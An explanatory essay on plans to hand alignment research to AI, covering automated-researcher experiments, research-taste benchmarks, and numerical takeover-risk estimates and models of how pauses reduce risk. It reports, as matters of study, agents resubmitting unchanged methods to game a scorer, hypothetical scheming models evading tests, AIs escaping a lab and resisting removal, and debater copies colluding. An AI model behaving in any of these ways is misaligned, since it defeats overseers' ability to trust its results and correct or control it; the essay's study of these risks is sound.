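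Small differences in the rate at which AI systems pass flaws on to their successors can compound. If each generation passes on 70% of its flaws, 17% remain after five generations, but at 110% the flaws grow by 61%. Nobody can yet measure this rate for an AI that designs its own successors, and people may no longer be in charge by the time it becomes clear over several generations.

The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months, yet it still describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. It also expresses doubt that companies will make the handoff deliberately. It expects them to keep adding capability until people are too slow to follow what is going on, leaving AI in charge by default.

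### Ten failures that a computer can score

The early steps of the plan already work on some narrow problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

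Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and send the model to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result where the other four could see and build on it.

The scoring made shortcuts difficult. For each failure, the agents had to improve the model on three to five tests at once. A method's score on each test was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count. Chen and colleagues also kept one test secret from the agents, to see whether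 the improvement carried over.

It did for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly improved behavior in longer simulated conversations. When agents optimized for a single test, the improvement did not generalize. Narrow training had similarly failed to generalize in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed part of its score to luck. Cost is a better argument for the agents. The model costs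 about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents can work for the full 48 hours for $960, not counting the graphics processors. One researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

Human direction did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well.

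Some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the experiment reveals little about how much cheating a scheming AI could hide.

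In the experiment most relevant to the larger plan, a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for it directly. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

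### Choosing between ideas without testing them

A safety team also has to make decisions that no benchmark can settle, such as which of two projects to spend the next six months on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers rated confidently and at least two points apart. A model sees both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

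The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that people would be right 77% of the time. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored so close to 50% that they may have been guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in either direction. It is therefore hard to tell from these results which model judges best, and even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance.

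*TASTE* is weak evidence about how far models lag behind people, though it gives no reason to trust them with the choice of projects. Before the discussions, researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, and the 77% applies to pairs selected because people agreed about them. A commenter on the LessWrong version calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done little thinking and no web searches. The benchmark also records which project people preferred, and nobody carried out both to see which was more useful, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right.

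Models do much better when they can run an experiment and see the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Human experts worked on the same problems with the same coding agent, and the best attempt at each problem became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could match their results with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

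Agents need less judgment about which methods will work when they can test them quickly. Chen and colleagues' agents did not need to know in advance which of 150 methods was best, because they could try them all. Trying every method is impossible when a trial takes months, or when the failure appears only in a system too dangerous to test. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see whether a fix works. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

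Results from other kinds of work fit this explanation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the research proposals they wrote with what scientists published in 2026. The models largely anticipated the broad directions but were far worse at anticipating the concrete approaches. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two lead Epoch's index of general capability.

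This unevenness could make the handoff more dangerous. To have the minimum capability, an AI must be good enough at every kind of research the handoff requires, including the kinds it is worst at. If AI's ability to judge ideas improves last, AI will already be extraordinarily good at capability research by the time it is good enough at alignment research, a possibility the roadmap recognizes. A company that waits for AI to become a good alignment researcher may then be deep in the takeoff period, with AI advancing faster than its staff can follow.

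### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The plan can fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can easily agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they can't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about an AI that could seize power is a fuzzy one, and people may make systematic errors when they judge it.

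If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a file name that the model taking the test might see.

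Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers start at even odds that a model is safe and run ten experiments, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. If the experiments are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten depend on the same uncertain assumption, such as that the model did not recognize any of them as tests, together they may be no stronger evidence than a single experiment, which would raise the probability to only 67%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model probably share more.

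In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But people might discover an error in a safety assessment only after it has led them to deploy a misaligned AI.

AI reviewers might catch errors that people miss, and human-only research would have its own blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make these errors too, but expect AI errors to be harder to find. They see two possible remedies. The first is to train agents on research that people can check and hope that the skill generalizes to research they cannot. Alignment training has achieved this kind of transfer only some of the time. The second, a form of scalable oversight, is to break hard judgments into pieces small enough to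 check, but it still lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

### Eight conditions at once

Another objection is that the plan needs many things to go right together. *What's the short timeline plan?* names several of them, and the arguments above add others:

- Nobody steals the model or sabotages its training.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not scheming undetected.
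- The company's leaders use that AI for safety.
- No war diverts it to other purposes.
- AI becomes good enough at fuzzy research.
- People recognize a bad result when they see one.
- Rivals do not catch up before the work is finished.
- The AI that takes over makes its successors better.

If each of the eight conditions had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight hold would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The plan would then be more likely to fail than to succeed.

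The conditions are probably not independent, however. A company in a desperate race might neglect security, safety research and careful checking all at once. If each condition still has a 90% chance of holding overall, this correlation makes the plan more likely to work, because more of the failures happen in the same attempts. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared cause that breaks all eight conditions. To keep the overall chance at 90%, each condition must fail independently 5.3% of the time when the shared cause is absent. The chance that the plan works is then 0.95 × 0.947⁸, or about 62%. If all eight conditions always held or failed together, it would be 90%.

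Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. More careful checking makes people more likely to catch a bad result, but it takes time, which makes a rival more likely to catch up. In the extreme case, no two of the eight conditions ever fail together. If each has a 10% chance of failing, those chances add up to 80%, and the plan works only 20% of the time.

Fallbacks improve the odds. If the first attempt fails, a company might try a different alignment method, or governments might impose a long delay that lets people do more of the research themselves. The table starts with the independent case and adds different kinds of fallback.

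| Fallback | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| A backup for each condition that works half the time | 66% |
| A separate second route, also with a 43% chance | 68% |
| A second route that shares four of the eight conditions | 58% |
| A separate second route, but people notice only half of the first route's failures | 55% |

Bowkis and colleagues' worry also applies to the last row, because a fallback is useless if people wrongly believe the first route has succeeded. The fallback also has to be available before the failure becomes irreversible, so preparing one in advance is more useful than promising to look for one later.

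The 90% figures are invented, and anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, especially if some are unnecessary. Each condition's probability should also be estimated given that the previous ones held, which may put it well above 90%. For instance, a company that has kept its models secure and passed outside checks for two years is more likely than most to spend its AI labor on safety. A long international pause has its own list of conditions too. The calculation is more useful for identifying which conditions the available routes share than for estimating the chance of success.

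### What experiments on weaker systems cannot show

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, has since left AISI and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies the problem partly with mathematics. He told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects AI to change in important ways once it becomes better than the people supervising it, and all existing evidence comes from systems below that point.

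He has seen training fail to carry over to a new task before. Around 2022, he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed polite, but it readily wrote racist poems. The team could change the training and try again, which may be impossible with an AI much smarter than its supervisors.

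Irving proposes studying the supervision problem directly, using mathematical models and scaled-down experiments. In one supervision method, two powerful AIs argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. Experiments with today's models show how this works when people can still check most of the arguments. A theorem could specify the conditions under which the honest side wins no matter how capable both sides are, or show that under some conditions a dishonest argument will always take too much work to refute. Either result would give companies a reason to scale up one method and abandon another without first building a system that reveals which works better.

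Theoretical work may also suit AI systems better than much other alignment research. Irving notes that models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. This gives them the quick feedback that helped Chen and colleagues' agents. Irving thinks companies have neglected theory because trial and error has worked so well for them.

But a proof applies only to a real AI that satisfies its assumptions. For example, a theorem about two debaters might assume that they cannot secretly cooperate, but two copies of the same model might well do so. Deciding whether the assumption holds is another fuzzy judgment that no proof checker can make. Irving does not expect theory to produce a complete proof of safety, and he favors slowing AI development now while the research continues. Negative results could be especially useful in making the case for a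 slowdown. If researchers proved that a method companies rely on must fail under conditions that more capable AI is likely to create, governments would have a specific reason to delay that AI until a better method was ready.

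## How much risk experts think extra time removes

Nobody has data on how much safer delaying advanced AI would make people, because no AI has taken over and no country has tried a long delay. A few researchers have given numerical estimates, mostly for AI takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly take control from people.

### Five plans, from ten years to almost no time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations the world might be in when dangerous AI arrives. Political will and the lead time available for safety work both decrease from Plan A to Plan E.

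| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Takeover risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
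| E | Hardly anyone | Almost none | 15% | 75% |

In Plan A, countries invest heavily in safety and keep the takeoff slow and controlled. In Plan C, the leading company spends the few months it has on misalignment, then makes a quick and possibly shaky handoff to AI. In Plan D, a team with little computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare a plausibly safe handoff.

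Charbel Raphael, a critic of the scheme, multiplied each plan's chance of happening by its takeover risk and added up the results. The overall takeover risk comes to about 38%, and Plans D and E account for 31.5 percentage points of it.

### Plans with more time also have more of everything else

Plan A has ten more years than Plan E and 68 points less risk, but about four-fifths of that reduction is reached by Plan C, which provides at most nine months. The largest single drop, 30 points, is between Plan E and Plan D. Both have almost no lead time, but in Plan D a few people are working on the problem. Another 25 points separate Plan D from Plan C, where the company gains some months and also has leaders willing to use them for safety.

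The later steps remove much less risk even though they add much more time. At the midpoint of each range, Plan B has about a year and a half more than Plan C and 7 points less risk. Plan A has eight years more than Plan B and 6 points less risk. Time accounts for only part of even these small reductions, since a country that secures a long lead for safety would probably also spend more money on safety and have more researchers working on it.

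The figures could also understate how much extra time reduces the risk. Governments are more likely to agree to a ten-year slowdown after a frightening incident, such as an AI copying itself out of a laboratory and resisting removal. That kind of incident is more likely if alignment is hard. Plan A's 7% may therefore describe an unusually difficult version of the problem, and the same ten years might lower the risk further in an average case. Greenblatt estimates the risk if a given plan happens, which is different from the effect of adding a year to Plan D and changing nothing else.

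### Why Greenblatt still favors work on Plans C and D

Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D. He gives them a combined probability of 70%, and they contribute two-thirds of the overall risk.

By his estimates, cutting the takeover risk in Plan D by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, would lower the overall risk by about 2 points. Cutting Plan A's risk by a tenth would lower the overall risk by less than 0.04 points, because Plan A probably won't happen. A campaign that moved 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 1.9 points, but it would have to double the chance of close international cooperation. Whether that is easier than cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth depends on politics and research, which the table doesn't cover.

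Moving the same 5 points from Plan D to Plan C would be worth 1.25 points. This might require persuading the leaders of only one company, so Greenblatt particularly emphasizes the staff and leadership of AI companies. In Plan E, where hardly anyone is trying, he thinks the priority is to create more political will.

### What another year might do

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2040 plan, makes a rougher comparison in *How to pace the US frontier*. In its example, takeoff at full speed lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the US government limited the risk each company may run, with outside assessors inside the companies estimating that risk, the chance of takeover might fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about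 both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

The 35-point reduction, too, includes effects other than extra time. Such rules would give companies reasons to choose safer designs, pay for better monitoring, and withdraw a model if they caught it trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. The group thinks that simply capping the share of computing power spent on AI research would work less well, partly because most of the time gained would come while AI was still relatively weak.

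The group's 40% is at least twice what Greenblatt gives for Plans B and C, even though the delays are similar in length. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Greenblatt is one of AI 2040's six named authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. His agreement with the group that more time helps is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected people would be.

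Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the six, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if something like the AI 2040 agreement happens. He gave this estimate in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. It is about double Greenblatt's 7% for a slowdown of similar length, though "total catastrophe" may include disasters other than takeover. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of such an agreement at 5% to 20%.

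Kokotajlo also doubts that a few months would achieve much. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he worries that testing would not reveal that an AI is misaligned. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safety measures could also make each training run slower. Kokotajlo expects the work to take more than a year, and thinks people probably could not finish it in ten years without help from AI. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish it in a few years.

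This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's table, in which the risk falls by 25 points once the leading company has a few months to spend. The two views are compatible if most of those 25 points come from the company taking safety seriously. If they come mostly from the extra time, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree about how much alignment work a short delay allows, and a company with a six-month lead would need to know who is right.

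More time lowers the risk only up to a point. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that a long agreement may collapse and gives a secret project longer to catch up.

### Whether the lead in Plan B is attainable

Plan B depends on the United States getting one to three years for safety work without an agreement with China. Charbel Raphael objected that competition from China may mean the United States would not really get this time. Greenblatt replied briefly that the US government could sabotage Chinese AI companies.

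AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead in raw capability. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered, so the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. That would be just enough for the low end of Plan B. A three-year lead would require something like sabotage or much tighter export controls. Theft could eliminate the lead, since American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. A company that slowed down while it improved its security might therefore end up further ahead than one that raced.

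Charbel Raphael also asked Claude to reconsider the 13% risk for Plan B, and Claude raised it to about 27%, with a 90% interval of 15% to 45%. This is weak evidence, because he had asked for a number "more accurate than 13%", which implied that 13% was wrong, and because Claude had mostly his side of the argument to work from.

Even if 27% is right, the overall risk rises by only 1.4 percentage points, because Greenblatt gives Plan B a 10% chance of happening. The larger consequence is that Plan B would then be more dangerous than Plan C, even though Plan B has government help and, in theory, more time. Charbel Raphael therefore applies the same doubt to Plan C, where the leading company also has to slow down while its rivals keep going.

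### Lower estimates from researchers and forecasters

Most AI researchers think catastrophe is much less likely than Greenblatt does. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In one version of the question in 2023, it asked how likely future AI advances were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given much higher numbers. In the December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, the median rose to 10%, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*. The question has no end date, so it covers AI that arrives in 2150 as well as AI that arrives in 2030.

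Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated a narrower risk, that AI causes human extinction by 2100. According to Globaia, AI experts put it at 3% and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, put it at 0.38%. These estimates exclude an AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless, which explains part of the gap with Greenblatt's 38%. They also predate most of the recent progress in AI.

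These surveys only set an upper limit on how much risk extra time could remove. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% without a slowdown cannot expect a slowdown to remove more than 5 percentage points. In Greenblatt's table, moving from Plan D to Plan C removes a little over half the risk. If the same fraction applies to everyone's estimate, the move removes 25 points from a starting risk of 45%, about 3 points from 5%, and about 0.2 points from 0.38%. People can therefore agree on what fraction of the risk extra time removes and still disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile.

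Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. An audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question that AI Impacts had put to researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys. Wording can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a survey published in 2023 in which rewording a question changed people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Since answers can change that much, the difference between 13% and 20% in Greenblatt's table should not carry much weight.

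### How anyone could check these numbers

Forecasters usually show they are reliable by comparing many of their predictions with what happens. These estimates can't be tested that way, because a takeover can happen only once and the world will follow at most one of Greenblatt's five plans. If the world follows Plan D and avoids a takeover, a 45% estimate and a 10% estimate will both look reasonable.

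Even the outcome is hard to define. AI Futures Project notes that a takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. A forecaster could count it from when a chief executive can no longer shut down the company's own data center, or only after a billion people have died. The earlier definition is more useful for preventing a catastrophe but harder to get people to agree on.

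Over the next year, people could check some of the assumptions behind the estimates by watching whether the American lead shrinks, whether companies with a lead spend it on safety, and how long developers take to find and fix serious flaws. If finding and fixing a flaw still typically takes seven months, as finding one of the Mythos 5-era break-ins did, a plan that relies on a two-month lead should look worse than it does now.

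It would also help to ask experts directly how the probability of solving alignment changes with the length of a delay, though their answers would still be guesses. Supporters of the AI 2040 plan have been trying to collect such estimates, but none of the surveys above includes the question. A good version of the question would hold constant the number of researchers, their computing power and the level of AI they can use, and change only the delay, from none to one, five and ten years.

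## A worked model of how time turns into safety

A mathematical model lets researchers vary the length of a delay while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with a real takeoff. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model, which has only one AI developer. It starts from the AI Futures Project's example, in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe and regulation lowers the risk to about 40%.

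Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes both figures as given, so the model is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. It helps work out what else someone who accepts the figures should believe. In particular, it shows how much the benefit of extra time depends on safety productivity, which nobody has measured. Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers the danger of later systems.

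### From monthly danger to the chance of catastrophe

A catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the rate at which it arrives, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard *H* is 0.12 after a year and the probability is 11%. The probability is slightly lower than *H* because people can lose control of AI only once, and the difference grows as *H* rises. A probability of 40% corresponds to an *H* of 0.511, and 75% corresponds to 1.386.

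Capability in the model runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over that period. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and a month at 1.20 would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in roughly the last three months, when AI is most dangerous and improving fastest.

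### Why slowing down can add risk

Gan divides the hazard into state risk and step risk, a distinction Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up with each month spent in a situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision, which becomes more likely the longer people lack a way to deflect asteroids. A misaligned model also has more chances to escape the longer it runs. Step risk comes with each advance in capability, such as training a stronger model whose properties are not yet known.

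Before any safety research, the hazard at capability *F* is

*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed

Here *h* is the state risk per month and *k* is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Suppose a developer takes two months to make an advance that would normally take one. The state risk doubles, because the developer runs systems at that level for twice as long. The step risk per month halves, so the total step risk over the two months stays the same.

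For example, suppose safety research achieves nothing and the full-speed hazard of 1.386 is half state risk and half step risk, or 0.693 each. If the developer takes twice as long at every level, the state risk doubles to 1.386 and the step risk stays at 0.693. The total hazard is then 2.079, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 87.5%.

Total step risk is independent of speed only if the hazard from advances is exactly proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine this assumption in a model of technology in general, where the hazard from advances depends on speed raised to some power. If the power is above 1, going faster adds step risk. That seems plausible for AI if developers start one training run before they understand the results of the last. With a power of 2, taking twice as long would halve the step risk. In the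 example above, the probability of catastrophe would still rise to 82%, because the added state risk is larger than the reduction in step risk. Even if slowing down removed all the step risk, the probability would only return to 75%.

Gan assumes an even split between state and step risk, which affects the result. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of step risk. If all the danger were step risk proportional to speed, slowing down without learning anything would neither help nor hurt.

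Stopping permanently would avoid the later steps, but the state risk would continue. In Gan's scenario, this risk is 0.00235 a month at the start of the takeoff period. If development halted permanently at that point and nobody learned anything, the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% after about 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of their paper, also argue that standing still is not safe once risky technology exists.

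### A year of safety research

Safety research enters the model as a stock of knowledge, *S*, which starts at zero and lowers both kinds of hazard:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

Adding 0.693 to *S* halves the hazard of every later system. In the main scenario, the developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, which adds 0.086 to *S* each month. Each month of research therefore cuts the hazard of every later system by 8.3%. Gan calls this rate the fitted productivity, because he chose it to match the AI Futures Project's figures.

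Suppose the developer stops advancing capability for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period but keeps doing safety research at the usual rate. It then follows the same path it would have followed without the pause. The calculation has three steps:

1. During the pause there is no step risk, and the state risk starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows. The whole year adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard.
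2. By the end of the year, *S* has grown by 12 × 0.0861, or 1.033. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.033), or 0.356, so the original 1.386 becomes 0.493.
3. The total is 0.511, which is a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The year of waiting adds so little risk because the pause comes when AI is least dangerous. The knowledge gained protects people later, when AI is most dangerous.

The table repeats the calculation for pauses of other lengths and other levels of productivity, keeping the full-speed risk at 75%. Only the result for a 12-month pause at the fitted productivity is Gan's own. The other rows come from putting different numbers into his formula.

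| Length of pause | Safety productivity | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Any | 1.386 | 75% |
| 12 months | Zero | 1.414 | 76% |
| 12 months | Half the fitted value | 0.849 | 57% |
| 12 months | Fitted value | 0.511 | 40% |
| 12 months | Twice the fitted value | 0.187 | 17% |
| 6 months | Fitted value | 0.838 | 57% |
| 24 months | Half the fitted value | 0.528 | 41% |
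| 24 months | Fitted value | 0.199 | 18% |

The knowledge gained in a pause is the number of months times productivity, so the reduction in risk depends roughly on that product. Six months at the fitted productivity lower the risk about as much as 12 months at half of it, and doubling productivity during a one-year pause lowers it about as much as adding a second year. The small differences come from the state risk of waiting longer.

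A campaigner who wins a year's delay and a research director who doubles what a year of research achieves therefore make each other's work more valuable. The model multiplies time by research productivity, so if either is zero, the other achieves nothing.

In the table, the developer's computing power stays constant during the pause. If it instead doubles every six months, the developer has four times as much after a year and can pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start would then lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%, even if research achieved nothing. The compute overhang looks helpful here only because step risk is proportional to speed in the model. If risk grows faster than speed, a developer that rushes through several advances after a pause could add risk.

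### Using the same year differently

Knowledge also depends on how much computing power goes to safety research. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since developers learn something from studying the models they have released. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of computing power. Raising the share from 5% to 55% makes learning only 2.16 times as fast.

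Safety research would reach the 55% share if it took over the half of the developer's computing power that normally goes to capability research. A 12-month pause at the start would then lower the risk from 75% to 15%, compared with 40% at the usual 5% share. If the developer instead gave all its computing power to customers, learning would continue at half the usual speed, and the same formula would put the risk at 57%. A law that only banned new capability for a year could produce any of these results.

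Safety research can also expand without a pause. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers taking the extra computing power from customers while capability advances on its usual schedule. If customers gave up the equivalent of about two months of service during the takeoff period, and safety research got more of their share early on, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%. This is a larger reduction than a six-month pause would achieve if safety research kept its usual share of computing power.

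### Where the productivity figure comes from

Gan chose the value of 0.086 to make a 12-month pause lower the risk to 40% in the model, so that result is not evidence that a real pause would do the same.

The AI Futures Project's 40% also matches Gan's pause only loosely. It describes the effect of capping each company's risk, which would also encourage safer designs and better monitoring. The project would rather slow down late in takeoff, when more capable AI can help with alignment, while Gan's pause comes at the very beginning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper on competing companies, acknowledges that assigning the 40% to such a pause is a modeling assumption.

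If extra time accounts for only about half of the 35-point reduction, safety productivity is about half the fitted value, as the 57% in the table implies. Safety productivity could also be much higher. Gan cites Dario Amodei's argument that safety researchers can achieve far more with today's models than with those of a few years ago.

Experiments on particular failures do not settle the question. Kutasov and colleagues reduced harmful actions in their tests from 22% of runs to about 1%. A 22-fold reduction would take three years at Gan's fitted productivity, so by that measure their research was very productive. But they measured how one model behaved in a few fictional scenarios, and nobody knows how much their methods lower the chance that a far more capable system takes control. *S* also includes only real protection, so a mistaken safety result adds nothing to it, even if every reviewer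 is convinced.

### Promising a limit on both risk and delay

A government might want to promise that its country's AI development will stay below some level of risk and will not fall too far behind a rival's. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is. Such a guarantee has to hold for every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

The risk ceiling in the main scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month for each. Under the deadline, each capability milestone can arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, about as long as the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. The takeoff period can therefore last at most 30 months.

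The most capable system is the hardest to keep below the ceiling. Without any safety research, its state risk would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That rate is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, learning would be 2.74 times as fast as usual and each halving would take 2.9 months, so the regulator would need at least 17.2 months.

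The required research fits into 30 months at the fitted productivity. At lower productivity it takes proportionally longer, and at 0.57 times the fitted value it takes the full 30 months. Below that, the developer cannot keep both promises under any plan. Pausing earlier or changing the order of the research does not help, because neither speeds up the research.

This calculation assumes that the systems are equally dangerous in every case, so less productive research also makes full-speed development riskier. At half the fitted productivity, the full-speed risk is 93.5%, whereas the table of pauses kept it at 75% whatever the productivity.

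The threshold of 0.57 is also generous to the regulator because it assumes that all computing power goes to safety research for the whole 30 months. Some must go to building the more capable systems.

### Learn, then replay

Gan's main plan for keeping both promises is learn-then-replay. For 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late.

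In the second stage, following the original path takes a smaller share of the developer's computing power. After a year the developer has four times as much, so the share falls from 50% to 12.5%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

The developer can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The threshold is above 0.57 partly because capability research uses some of the computing power, but mainly because the developer repeats the original path at full pace and so faces step risk as well as state risk. Without safety research, the final hazard would then be twice as high, and the developer has to cut it about 115-fold. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether another plan would work.

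Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69, and 2% at the fitted productivity. The ceiling explains only part of this low risk, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan also simulates a developer that goes at full speed until it reaches the same ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there. This developer uses the same year of delay, but its risk at the fitted productivity is 64.5%. It does much of its extra research late and keeps giving customers their usual share of computing power.

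If research is unproductive, enforcing the ceiling this way can increase the risk. Suppose the full-speed risk is 75% and research productivity is a quarter of the fitted value. Staying below the ceiling would then delay development by 52 months and raise the risk to 95%, because the hazard, though lower, lasts so much longer.

Learn-then-replay is hard on customers, who get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The percentage is fairly small only because AI services improve enormously in the model. At full speed, the first two years provide just 7% of the five-year value.

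If a regulator had enough evidence to rule out productivity below the fitted value, it could choose a version that takes less value from customers. The developer could spend 7.5 months on learning and then give 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but they would still lose about half of the value over the first two years. The remaining risk would be 8% at the fitted productivity.

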